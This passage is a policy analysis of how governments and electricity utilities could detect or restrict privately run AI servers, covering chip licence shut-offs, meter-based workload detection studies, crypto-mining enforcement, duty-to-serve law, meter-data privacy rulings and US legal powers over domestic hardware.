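A system that can stop every unlicensed chip would be a valuable target. Petrie warns that a thief with the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, while an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys could disable the chips permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several organisations to sign each licence. But a technical failure or political dispute at any additional signatory could delay renewals.

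Owners would also take on new risks. In Petrie's firmware design, switching off a chip forfeits the rest of its current licence, so a small office that shuts down its server every night would use up licences much faster than a data centre. A sealed enclosure could make repairs harder, and if it were designed to destroy the chip when it detected tampering, a false alarm could ruin an expensive server. Petrie and Aarne therefore list rare false alarms and easy maintenance among their design goals.

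Political control is harder to address through engineering. Suppose a German hospital runs its own server with chips that need a new US government licence every week. In a trade dispute, the US could stop the server remotely by not renewing the licence. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote shut-offs, because countries that import chips would depend on the few that design them. A government could use the same power at home against a critic, or let large AI companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

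Petrie and colleagues acknowledge "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard requires several major states to approve any rule, but that protects a government better than it protects a company whose own government has agreed to the rule. Permanent basic rights would help private owners more, since a chip that could always run approved models would stay useful after a licence lapsed. But nobody could easily correct a mistake in those rights later, or withdraw approval from a model that turned out to be dangerous.

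Chips could also produce signed records without having a shut-off mechanism. An owner who refused to share the records might lose a contract or permission to buy more hardware, but the server would keep running. This seems more proportionate for most private deployments, because a shut-off mechanism would put every owner at risk without helping the regulator identify which of them intended harm.

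## What does an electricity meter reveal about AI use?

An electricity meter's advantage over the counters inside a chip is that it belongs to the utility, so it keeps working even if the server's owner doesn't cooperate or the server is never connected to the internet. But it measures only the electricity a whole building takes from the grid. What a utility can learn about AI from that depends on how often it reads the meter and what else in the building uses power.

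### From monthly totals to continuous readings

The simplest meters keep a running total, which the utility reads about once a month. An eight-accelerator server at full power adds about 10,000 kWh a month, so an office that normally uses 4,000 kWh would use 14,000. The total doesn't show whether the extra load ran day and night or only in working hours.

Smart meters produce interval data. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)'s *Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2013) defines an advanced (smart) meter as one that records use at least hourly and sends the readings at least daily. Many record every 15 minutes, which gives the utility about 2,900 readings a month instead of one. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), the United States had 128.4 million advanced meters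 in 2023, which was 76.8% of all meters and more than 70% in each class of customer.

Many businesses also pay for their peak demand, the highest average power in any one interval of the month. The utility learns from this figure how large a connection the customer needs, but little about the machine drawing the power. A server that draws 14 kW for a quarter of an hour adds as much to the peak as one that draws 14 kW all month.

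Very large sites send the grid operator continuous telemetry, often every few seconds, because their behaviour can disturb the whole network. In 2024 a line fault in Virginia led data centres to drop 1,500 megawatts of load within 82 seconds (Vercellino, Willard et al., *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, 2026). In September 2025 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, recommended that utilities monitor such customers with devices that feed operators' dashboards, according to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*. The replies showed that utilities generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads, so NERC (2026) issued an alert at its highest level in May.

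In the alert, NERC asks for technical details such as a site's electrical size and how fast its load can change. Recipients had to answer 33 questions by August, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* says that sites above 20 megawatts may eventually have to register. Twenty megawatts would power more than 140 of the 140-kilowatt racks described earlier, so the closest monitoring would apply to sites far larger than most private deployments. NERC wants the data to keep the grid stable, not to find out what the computers are doing.

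### How software picks out an appliance

Engineers can often work out which appliances a building contains from its total power use alone. George Hart and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the basic method in the 1980s:

1. Record the building's power use over time.
2. Find the sudden steps up and down.
3. Pair each step up with a later step down of the same size.
4. Compare the size, duration and timing of each pair with those of known appliances.

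A kettle adds about 3 kW for three minutes, while a refrigerator adds a small load at regular intervals all day. Software can easily separate the two if the meter takes a reading every second, but 15-minute readings make appliances harder to separate. The kettle uses 0.15 kWh, the same as a gaming computer drawing 0.8 kW for about 11 minutes, so either would add the same amount to a single 15-minute reading.

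Large loads that run for hours are still visible in interval data. An analyst looking for a server would probably start with the quietest hours of the night. Suppose a design studio's power use at 3 a.m. rises from its usual 3 kW to 15 kW and stays there on later nights. A busy AI server would explain the change, but so would a cold store or a ventilation system left on by mistake. Software could rank these explanations if it were trained on data from many customers known to own AI servers, but utilities probably have few such examples.

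### What training and inference look like

Vercellino and colleagues at the National Laboratory of the Rockies measured the power use of servers with four H100 chips each, every tenth of a second. When they fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters, the servers spent about three minutes loading. Power use then swung rapidly between high and low, because the chips calculate together and then wait while they exchange results. The swings grew as the researchers added servers. Power use varied even more when they trained an image model on 16 servers, ranging from about 12 to 48 kW, partly because the software repeatedly paused training to generate test images.

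During inference, power rose with the rate of requests and then levelled off. One server drew about 2.8 kW at 25 requests a second and hardly more at higher rates. Meter readings could therefore show whether a server was busy, but not whether it was overloaded. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes rapid changes in power during inference too, as chips switch between reading prompts, generating tokens and waiting. Reading prompts takes the most power.

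To see longer patterns, Vercellino and colleagues simulated whole data centres over a year. In a 1-megawatt inference site, based on Microsoft's records of real requests, demand rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. Their simulated 10-megawatt site for training and fine-tuning also had a daily rhythm, because people tend to submit jobs during the day, so a daily rhythm alone doesn't show that a site is running inference. At 80% utilisation both patterns became much flatter.

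| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Within seconds | Fairly regular swings as chips calculate and exchange results | Irregular changes as requests arrive and finish |
| Within a day | Steady in a long run, but many short jobs can follow working hours | Follows the users, unless the machine is always busy |
| When requests increase | No response | Rises, then levels off |
| In 15-minute data | The rapid swings average out | Often resembles an ordinary business |

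The last row matters most for a private server. In the simulation, an idle server drew 420 watts, about 15% of what a busy one drew. If a B300 server behaves similarly, the power use of one that only office staff use would rise and fall with that of the lights and air conditioning. A company that runs AI agents overnight would stand out more, even though its activity would be no more suspicious.

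Total electricity use is no better at distinguishing training a model from using it to answer questions. In Ansari's example, training BLOOM, a large open model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. One modern rack can draw almost as much while answering questions.

### Could a faster meter do better?

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed software to detect the regular power swings of a large training run from outside the building. The swings repeat about once a second, but their rate drifts, so the software tracks the changes. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data. It wrongly flagged 1% of the five-minute periods in which the site was mainly running inference.

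A 1% error rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from many periods, which reduced false alarms to three in 2,000 simulated days.

The software needs at least two readings a second, while an ordinary smart meter records one every 15 minutes. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A utility could install a faster meter at a large site, but doing this for every business that might own a server would be expensive. The signal also comes mainly from many chips working in step. On a single older A100, it changed the power draw by only about 0.4%.

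Other activities can produce a similar rhythm, including some bulk inference and a chip's own power management. The simulations are a reasonable guide to what such a meter might achieve, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real multi-chip site to test them on. Their software is also designed to detect training and treats inference as innocent. Most private operators want to run inference, which even a perfect version of this detector would not flag.

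Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, came closer to detecting AI use of any kind. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and recorded it running 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. Software then sorted five-second recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models new to it. But the probe was inside the machine and took 10 million readings a second from one chip, whereas a utility's meter sits outside the building and measures the combined power use of everything in it.

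The method in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) needs only the chip's own readings, taken about once a second, which include temperature and memory use as well as power. A utility cannot see these readings unless the owner agrees to send them.

A utility also cannot reliably convert energy into an amount of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy each operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, so very different workloads can produce the same power reading. Even with a perfect meter on an A100, they could not rule out, in the worst case, hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because some formats run faster than others. They could narrow the range a great deal with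 extra information, such as the results of rerunning the declared work, but a utility would not have it.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Heim and colleagues cite 95% accuracy for recognising AI workloads, a figure from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022). Ansari's survey presents the figure as accuracy in identifying AI training, which makes the result sound much more useful to a utility than it is.

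The data came from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. The labelled part consists of 3,430 AI training jobs, covering ten families of model and 26 variants (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*). The task was to identify which model a job was training. Because every labelled job was AI, the task did not include distinguishing AI from other computing, such as a weather simulation or a film studio's graphics.

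It also had far better information than a meter provides. Weiss and colleagues used seven sensor readings for each chip, all from inside the data centre: how hard the chip was working, how busy its memory was, how much memory was free, how much was in use, two temperatures and the power draw.

The accuracy may be slightly overstated. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings. Weiss and colleagues appear to have divided the recordings, rather than the jobs, into training and test sets. If so, the software could have been trained on one chip's recording and then tested on a very similar one from the same job.

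Power draw alone can still be informative when measured close to the machine. Heim and colleagues mention classifiers that used only power and reached similar accuracy on scientific computing jobs. But Ansari found in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises a false alarm. Kimpson and colleagues have since reported a false-alarm rate for simulated data centres with fast meters. There still seems to be none for interval data from ordinary businesses.

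### One true alarm in a hundred

The missing rate matters because few customers own AI servers. In an invented example, a utility has 100,000 business customers, 50 of whom have an AI server. Its software correctly classifies 95% of the customers with a server and 95% of those without.

- True alarms: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5, or about 48
- False alarms: 99,950 × 0.05 = 4,997.5, or about 5,000

Only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct. If staff spent two hours on each, they would need 10,000 hours, more than a year's work for five people, to find 48 servers that their owners are probably using lawfully. Half of the alarms would be correct only if the software wrongly flagged no more than about one ordinary customer in 2,000.

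Better information about the customers would help more than running the test again the next month, because if a bakery's refrigerators look like a server in March, they will probably look like one in April. Suppose the utility had a list of 1,000 businesses that had bought powerful computers, including all 50 with AI servers. The same software would then raise 48 true alarms and about 48 false ones. But a government with such a list would already know where to look, and would need the meter only to check whether a machine was still running.

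### How utilities find illegal miners

Utilities already help the police find cryptocurrency miners, who run specialised computers day and night and sometimes steal the electricity. In Malaysia, the authorities have seized more than 75,000 mining machines and arrested 629 people since 2022, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) gives a total of 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids up to May 2026, in a campaign that police run with the national utility.

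That is about 25 machines per raid. A typical mining machine draws around 3.5 kW, so an average site would draw nearly 90 kW, more than half as much as a full AI rack. Some sites are smaller. In July, Johor police arrested three men and seized 71 machines from four premises, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026).

Electricity theft makes cryptocurrency mining sites much easier to find. Many miners bypass the meter or tap the power line directly, so the utility supplies more electricity to a street than the meters there record. Engineers can trace the missing power to one transformer and then to a few buildings. If a private AI operator pays for all its electricity, the meters record everything it uses and there is no missing power to trace.

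Even with this advantage, the campaign has probably missed most sites. ChinaTechNews.com reports official estimates of about 14,000 illegal sites over five years and losses of roughly $1.1 billion, or nearly $80,000 per site. There were less than a quarter as many raids as sites, although the two counts cover slightly different periods. The problem extends well beyond Malaysia, as the title of Deutsche Welle's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) suggests.

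Xinhua reported an early use of the same method in China in 2018, when police in Tianjin seized 600 mining computers after the grid operator noticed abnormal use and losses on the line reached 28%. China banned all mining in 2021, so even miners who paid for their electricity were breaking the law. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, using miners' internet addresses, estimated that about a fifth of the world's bitcoin mining was still in China in early 2022. Large-scale computing evidently continued for months after the ban, even though the state owned the grid and the government strongly wanted to stop it.

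Iran licenses some cryptocurrency miners and pursues the rest, who often use heavily subsidised electricity. In June 2021 police found 7,000 machines in a disused factory in Tehran, their largest seizure until then. But the state electricity company has offered rewards to people who report illegal miners, which suggests that it can't find enough of them from its own data.

Investigators can also mistake the reason for heavy electricity use. In 2021 British police raided an industrial unit near Birmingham that they believed was a cannabis farm, partly because of the heat it gave off. They found about 100 mining computers and an illegal electricity connection. The account holder is also not always the operator. Yahya (2026), in *Pemilik rumah sewa jadi mangsa pelombongan Bitcoin berdepan tuntutan TNB*, reports that Malaysian landlords face claims of hundreds of thousands of ringgit from the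 national utility because of bitcoin mining in homes they had rented out.

### What a meter shows at each size

The table assumes that the owner pays for the electricity and that the utility has interval data, except at the largest site.

| Deployment | What the readings would show | What the utility could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming computer or small workstation, up to 0.8 kW | A small rise, if any | Nothing about AI |
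| Server with eight B300s, 14 kW | An extraordinary load in a home, a noticeable one in a small office, perhaps nothing in a factory | The customer probably has a large new machine |
| Full rack in the owner's building, 140 kW | A clear increase in most buildings | A large new load, possibly computing |
| Two racks in a colocation data centre, 280 kW | A small part of the building's total | Nothing about the individual tenant |
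| Cluster of 25 megawatts | A major site that the utility planned for in advance | The site is a data centre, and a fast meter might detect a large training run |

A utility has the best chance of detecting an AI server in a home. The average American household averages about 1.2 kW over the year. An electric car can draw as much as a server while it charges, but usually for only a few hours, so a utility could look for homes that stay above 10 kW all week. It would still need other evidence to tell an AI server from cryptocurrency mining or indoor plants under grow lights. Solar panels and batteries complicate the search, because the utility's meter normally records only what the building exchanges with the grid.

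Better meters could help identify the type of machine more accurately, but like a chip's own counters, they could not reveal its users' purpose. They also could not identify the model, because a rack running Kimi K3.1 Pro for a few hundred agents and a rack running a smaller model for thousands of people can both draw 140 kW.

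## May a utility report or disconnect a customer for running AI?

A utility can at most infer from meter readings that a customer probably has a large new machine. A shop with doubts about a buyer could refuse the next sale, but an electricity utility usually can't refuse service, because it has a legal duty to serve almost everyone in its area. Privacy law also limits what it may tell the police.

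### The duty to serve

Justice Riley (2025) explains the bargain behind this duty in *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)*, a Canadian appeal judgment about electricity for cryptocurrency mining. A utility gets the exclusive right to sell electricity in an area, at prices that give its investors a fair return. In exchange, it must serve all customers there reliably and let a public commission regulate its prices. Utility law in most of the United States follows the same pattern.

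In British Columbia, a utility must supply any premises within 200 metres of its line if the owner or occupier asks. The utilities commission can release the utility from this duty only after a hearing and for proper cause. Approved tariffs set the price and conditions for each class of customer, so the utility can't add a condition for a customer it distrusts.

A utility may treat customers differently unless this amounts to "undue discrimination". In 2015 the province's commission approved a special rate for ships that plug in while in port, because they use electricity in an unusual way. Two years later it rejected the idea of a lower rate for poor households, because that rate would depend on who the customers were rather than how they used power.

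Riley also reviews older water cases that followed similar principles. In 1907 Canada's Supreme Court ruled against the city of Hamilton for charging distilleries more for water than other businesses. In 1951 an Ontario court struck down by-laws that cut off water to a rendering plant because the public objected to its smell. The law allowed the city to cut off water only for unpaid bills. A utility that disconnected a customer for running an unpopular AI model would be in much the same position as that city.

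These cases do not rule out a special rate for AI customers if they impose unusual costs on the grid. That would be hard to show for a single rack, because a supermarket can draw as much power.

EU law also requires member countries to guarantee households an electricity supply at reasonable prices, and lets them extend this guarantee to small businesses. Network operators can refuse a connection for lack of capacity, but must give their reasons.

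### British Columbia's pause on mining

Conifex, a forestry company, planned two computing sites of 150 megawatts each, initially for cryptocurrency mining. In December 2022 British Columbia's cabinet ordered an 18-month pause on connecting new miners. BC Hydro, the public utility that supplies about 95% of the province's electricity, removed both sites from its connection queue.

Conifex argued that the order discriminated against it because of how it would use the electricity. It also argued that serving it would not burden anyone else, because the tariff already made new industrial customers pay for their connections.

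The courts rejected both arguments. At 95% utilisation, the two sites would have used about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, more than twice as much as BC Hydro's largest existing customer site. All pending mining requests totalled an estimated 16 million megawatt-hours, enough for 1.5 million homes. Even if Conifex paid for its own connection, BC Hydro would have to find more electricity, which would raise everyone's bills. Riley therefore accepted that miners' "electrical consumption characteristics" could justify different treatment.

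The ruling is less useful to a utility that wants to refuse customers on its own initiative. Cabinet gave the order, and the court asked only whether cabinet had interpreted its powers reasonably. The court also said that cabinet could consider broader policy reasons than the commission could. The lower-court judge thought a complete moratorium, rather than a pause, would need new legislation. In 2024 the province passed a law that explicitly allowed it to regulate power for mining.

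### From mining to AI

The pause has since become a lasting ban. The Government of British Columbia's *Cryptocurrency Power Regulation* (2024) forbids BC Hydro to supply new mining projects, but on lower-voltage lines the ban applies only to projects of at least 2.5 or 5 megawatts, depending on the voltage, so small miners can still get electricity.

To avoid the restrictions, Conifex told BC Hydro in May 2024 that the sites would serve AI companies instead, and asked to keep the same connection requests. The Government of British Columbia's *Data Centre Facility and Hydrogen Production Facility Power Supply Regulation* (2026), which took effect in February, later limited power for AI as well. It defines an AI data centre as one that uses at least 10% of its electricity for AI calculations, the related data or the supporting equipment.

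New data centres of 10 megawatts or more must now compete for power. BC Hydro can give AI sites 300 megawatts over two years, plus any of the 100 megawatts set aside for conventional data centres that those centres don't take. No request can exceed 145 megawatts, so Conifex would have to shrink each of its sites slightly to compete.

This regulation treats customers according to the kind of computing they do, which makes it the closest existing model for a utility rule about AI. BLG's *Data centre regulation in British Columbia* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns that the limits also apply when the owner of an existing site changes what it uses electricity for. The regulation doesn't specify how BC Hydro would check the 10% share. A meter cannot measure that share, so BC Hydro would presumably rely on the customer's declaration.

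Bloomberg Government's *Canadian Province Moves to Limit AI Power Use, Ban Crypto Mining* (2025) reports that British Columbia wants to favour mines and natural gas facilities because they provide more jobs and revenue. When choosing between data centres, BC Hydro considers costs, local benefits, environmental effects, where the operator was incorporated and how it would keep data from being disclosed outside Canada. The last two criteria concern who controls the data and have little to do with the grid. BC Hydro doesn't ask which model a site will run or whether its users are trustworthy.

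A private operator with 70 racks of 140 kilowatts each would need 9.8 megawatts, which is below the threshold. Other Canadian provinces have also focused on large sites. Alberta limited new large connections to a total of 1,200 megawatts until 2028, and BLG reports that two projects took all of it. *New Brunswick to put proposed data centres through five-point test* (Kervin, 2026) reports that the province announced the test in November and that it covers proposals already under review.

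### Special rates in Washington State

Public utilities in central Washington wrote some of the first tariffs for computing because cheap hydroelectric power had attracted many cryptocurrency miners. Chelan County's utility created a rate for server farms and similar businesses that use at least 250 kWh per square foot a year. One eight-accelerator server running at full power would bring a 490-square-foot (46-square-metre) office to that level, although a single server would not normally be considered a server farm.

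Neighbouring Grant County received requests for several times its average load. In 2018 it created a higher rate for "evolving industries", based on the risks that one industry would dominate demand, that its businesses would fail, and that a regulatory change would shut them down. Miners sued, and federal courts sided with the utility in 2020 and 2021.

The third risk could matter for AI. If governments were seriously considering a ban on some kinds of private AI, a utility could argue that its AI customers might shut down and leave others to pay for new power lines. It could then ask for a deposit or a higher price. That argument would justify protecting the utility's money, but not investigating what a customer's model does.

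### Texas and the federal regulator

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in June 2025, sets rules for customers whose total load at one site exceeds 75 megawatts, or a lower threshold if the state's utility commission sets one. Seventy-five megawatts is enough to power about 535 of the 140-kilowatt racks. The threshold is based only on electrical load, so it applies to a steelworks as well as a data centre.

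These customers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and show that they control the land. They must disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change or withdraw this one. This helps planners avoid building for the same project twice. They must also describe any backup generators able to supply at least half their demand. The utility can't sell the information about other requests or share it with anyone except the commission and the grid operator, ERCOT.

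The law also requires utilities to cut power in some circumstances. During a severe shortage, ERCOT can have utilities order large customers to switch to backup generators or use less power. Large customers that connect to the high-voltage network after 2025 must also accept cuts when ERCOT orders blackouts to protect the grid, with exemptions for critical industrial sites and natural gas facilities. The terms would be the same whether a data centre's AI answers medical questions or writes malware.

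One of the law's aims, according to Texas Legislature documents, is to protect residential customers from outages. In June 2026, the trade publication Utility Dive reported that ERCOT was tracking more than 438 gigawatts of requests from large customers, nearly 90% of it for data centres, though many of the projects will never be built. That month the state commission approved a process for studying projects of 75 megawatts or more in batches.

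Texas officials distinguish between regulating a data centre's electrical equipment and regulating its business. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* quotes a commission lawyer, Floyd Walker, who compared the state's technical standards to rules for home wiring, which affect homeowners without regulating them. A representative of other industrial customers threatened to sue if the standards covered her members, arguing that ERCOT lacks the expertise to set requirements for gas terminals or chip factories. ERCOT has no more expertise in judging AI models.

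Some American tariffs name data centres. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved one that requires new data centres above 25 megawatts to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. The tariff protects other customers from paying for power lines that nobody needs.

Federal policy currently favours faster connections. In October 2025 the Energy Department called for "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection of large customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). On 18 June 2026 FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules. FERC found that the existing rules appeared unjust or unduly discriminatory because they lacked clear and complete terms, according to National Law Review's *FERC “Show Cause Orders”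 Seek to Accelerate Large Load Interconnections* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* says the orders don't change any tariff by themselves.

Developers are also willing to fight a utility's terms. *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements* (Howland, 2026) describes a dispute in which a developer accuses the Illinois utility ComEd of using its monopoly to block a planned data centre. A utility that refused service because of what an AI model might do would invite the same complaint, and it would have no engineering study to support its decision.

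### When reading a meter is a search

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents had pointed a thermal camera at an Oregon house to look for heat from cannabis grow lamps. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was a search and normally needed a warrant, because the camera was not in general public use and revealed details of the home that the agents could otherwise have learned only by going inside. The same reasoning would apply if police used such a camera to look for an AI server in somebody's basement.

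A federal appeals court applied this protection to smart meters in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electricity utility and recorded residents' use every 15 minutes. The court held that collecting these readings was a search, since they could reveal what people did at home. It still allowed the city to collect them without a warrant, because the city used them to run the grid and not to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that they might rule differently if the city took readings more often or made them easily available to the police.

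That warning affects the detection methods that need a reading every second or faster. If a public utility installed such meters in homes to look for AI, neither of the reasons for upholding Naperville's programme would apply. The two rulings offer less protection to a company with a rack on business premises, because they rely heavily on the special privacy of the home.

The police can still ask for an individual customer's records. In *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association* (2012), another federal appeals court enforced a subpoena for the electricity records of three Alaskan homes in a drug investigation. The agents didn't need a warrant, though the case predates *Naperville* and involved a privately run cooperative.

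### The Sacramento tips

For more than a decade, police asked the Sacramento Municipal Utility District several times a year to search the records of all its 650,000 customers, not just those of particular suspects, for signs of cannabis growing. Staff looked for high monthly electricity use and suspicious patterns in hourly readings. According to the EFF, a digital rights group whose lawyers represented the people who sued, the utility gave police more than 33,000 tips. That is about one for every 20 customers, although it may have reported some homes more than once.

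The threshold for high use fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 by 2023, according to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025). An eight-accelerator server alone would exceed either figure. A large house with air conditioning might exceed the lower one, and the utility's analysts admitted that such homes could look suspicious.

Tuccille, a columnist for Reason magazine, recounts that sheriff's deputies acting on one wrong tip came to a man's home, accused him of growing cannabis and threatened to arrest him when he refused a search.

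In November 2025 a California court ordered the programme to end. State law lets a public utility give customer data to the police for an ongoing investigation, but the court held that regularly searching whole postal districts, without a report of a crime, was not an investigation. It dismissed a separate claim that the programme violated the state constitution.

The EFF concludes that utilities throughout California now need evidence of a particular crime before they disclose data to the police. This is a sensible reading of the statute, but a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. The case also depended on California's privacy statute, so a utility in a state without such a law might face a different result. Still, searching for private AI would be harder to defend than searching for cannabis, since growing cannabis without permission was at least an offence.

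### European rules on meter data

In the EU, a household's meter readings are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company needs a legal basis to collect them, must collect only what its stated purpose requires, and can't keep them longer than necessary. Utilities ordinarily use readings for billing and running the network. Looking for AI servers would be a new purpose, and a utility would struggle to show that it needed everyone's readings to do so.

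The GDPR is more permissive about reporting individual crimes. Under its recitals, a company can have a legitimate interest in reporting a possible criminal act to the authorities, in one case or several connected ones, unless a duty of secrecy prevents it. An engineer who found stolen electricity and a room full of servers could probably report both, but a monthly list of every home with a high night-time load would not count as this kind of report.

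The GDPR protects people, so it mostly doesn't cover companies' own data. But the EU's electricity directive requires network operators to keep commercially sensitive information confidential unless the law requires disclosure. A biotechnology company's power use could reveal how much computing it has, so the operator couldn't freely pass that data to a ministry or a competitor.

### Asking the operators directly

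A government can also ask companies how much electricity they use instead of searching meter data. In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) ordered cryptocurrency miners to report the location, electricity use and equipment of their sites. It used an emergency procedure to start without the usual public comment period.

A mining company and a Texas industry group sued in February. The next day, a federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, finding that the agency had probably not shown an emergency serious enough to justify skipping the comment period. In March the agency agreed to stop the survey, destroy the answers it had received and seek comments on any new version. The case ended without a ruling on whether the questions themselves were lawful, and the agency has long had the power to run compulsory energy surveys.

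In 2026 the agency began pilot surveys of data centres in Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia. Texas also requires cryptocurrency mines above 75 megawatts to register. Like the European energy reports, the surveys and the Texas register collect information about sites and their equipment but do not require operators to say what their computing is for. A survey that asked about AI use could give a government a better national total than meter readings would, but dishonest operators could lie or not respond.

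### What a utility could do about one server

A utility employee might suspect that a small accountancy firm is running an AI server because its consumption has risen by 10,000 kWh a month. The table gives the usual position in such a case in the US and Europe, though details differ between states and countries.

| Step | Without a new law | What would need a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The utility can keep readings for billing and running the grid | Fast metering of ordinary customers to look for AI |
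| Disclose on request | It can answer a warrant, court order or valid subpoena about a named customer | Regular police searches of all customers' data |
| Report unprompted | It can often report specific evidence of a crime, subject to local privacy law | A duty to report customers who seem to run AI |
| Cut off | It can act over unpaid bills, stolen power, danger to the network or a court order | Disconnection for running AI, or a certain kind of AI |

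An investor-owned American utility has somewhat more freedom to report a customer than a government-owned one, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those acting for it. But a court could treat the utility as acting for the government if it searched its records at the request of the police. State privacy laws and the utility's own tariff may also prevent it from reporting.

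The employee could call the firm to ask whether its wiring can handle the load. If the new machine, or any other equipment such as a pottery kiln, threatened to overload the local transformer, the utility could require an upgrade or disconnect the firm until it was safe to reconnect.

A statute on disconnection might resemble American telephone law. Since 1961, phone companies have had to cut off a line after the police notify them in writing that somebody is using it for illegal interstate gambling. The company must give the customer reasonable notice, and the customer can challenge the decision in court. The law also shields companies from lawsuits for complying.

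California once had a looser rule, under which phone companies disconnected customers on the word of the police. The state's Supreme Court rejected it in *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966) and required the police to first show a magistrate that they had probable cause. A similar law for AI would have to define an offence narrowly enough for a magistrate to recognise it. The magistrate should also require stronger evidence than for disconnecting a phone line, because cutting off the electricity would stop the building's heating and fire alarms as well as the server.

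## What legal powers reach hardware already inside a country?

Suppose an engineering firm in Billings, Montana, buys an eight-accelerator server from a dealer in Denver and runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on it. The dealer can refuse the sale, but no American law requires it to investigate how the firm will use the server. The most detailed rules that sellers follow are export controls, which hardly apply to a sale between two American companies.

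### Where export law stops

Selling a server from Denver to a buyer in Billings is not an export, because the server stays in the United States, and BIS's transfer rules apply only within foreign countries. The sale would still not be an export if the buyer were the American subsidiary of a Chinese group, although a sale to the group's German subsidiary would need a licence. The remote access rule also concerns data centres abroad.

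A few parts of export law apply at home. A dealer can't sell a server if it knows the buyer is about to ship it abroad illegally. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, but "technology" here means information such as chip designs, and a foreign employee who types questions into a firm's model normally receives none. Americans also need permission to support certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services, wherever they do the work, but few private operators will ever have such customers.

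### The 2023 reporting duty

In October 2023, President Biden ordered owners of very large computing clusters to report them. This was the one federal duty that covered domestic hardware, and it was based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 of the Act allows the government to demand information through surveys, subpoenas and inspections. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a $10,000 fine or a year in prison.

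The order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second did not specify how many bits each operation used. Reaching it takes 93 racks of GB300s at four bits or 278 at eight, and both are far larger than most private deployments. In September 2024 BIS proposed making the reports quarterly and expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

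A later president could issue a similar order, provided Congress keeps renewing the Act, most of which expires periodically. The earlier order placed the duty on owners, but the government could also use section 705 on sellers. BIS has run compulsory industry surveys under that section, including one in 2024 about American companies' use of older Chinese-made chips, so it could plausibly ask Nvidia and the server makers for their domestic sales records. A single survey of the country's computing capacity would fit the Act's purpose fairly well, but a permanent register of everyone who owns an AI server would be much harder to justify on defence production grounds.

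### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come largely from abroad, and the transactions must involve property in which a foreign party has an interest. An American firm's use of an American server meets neither condition by itself.

The 1977 Act might apply to the model, because Kimi comes from a Chinese company. In 2019 President Trump used the Act to let the Commerce Department prohibit technology deals with suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. In June 2024 the department used this power to ban Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling or updating its software in the United States. That ban is the closest precedent for a federal ban on a domestic technology sale, but customers who kept using their existing copies faced no penalty. A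 similar order against Moonshot AI might stop American companies from hosting or reselling its models, but the copy in Billings would keep working.

Such an order would also face a legal obstacle, because the 1977 Act bars the president from using it to restrict the exchange of "informational materials". Two federal courts relied on this exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Nobody has tested whether model weights count as such materials. The Supreme Court has also read the Act narrowly, holding in February 2026 that it does not authorise tariffs.

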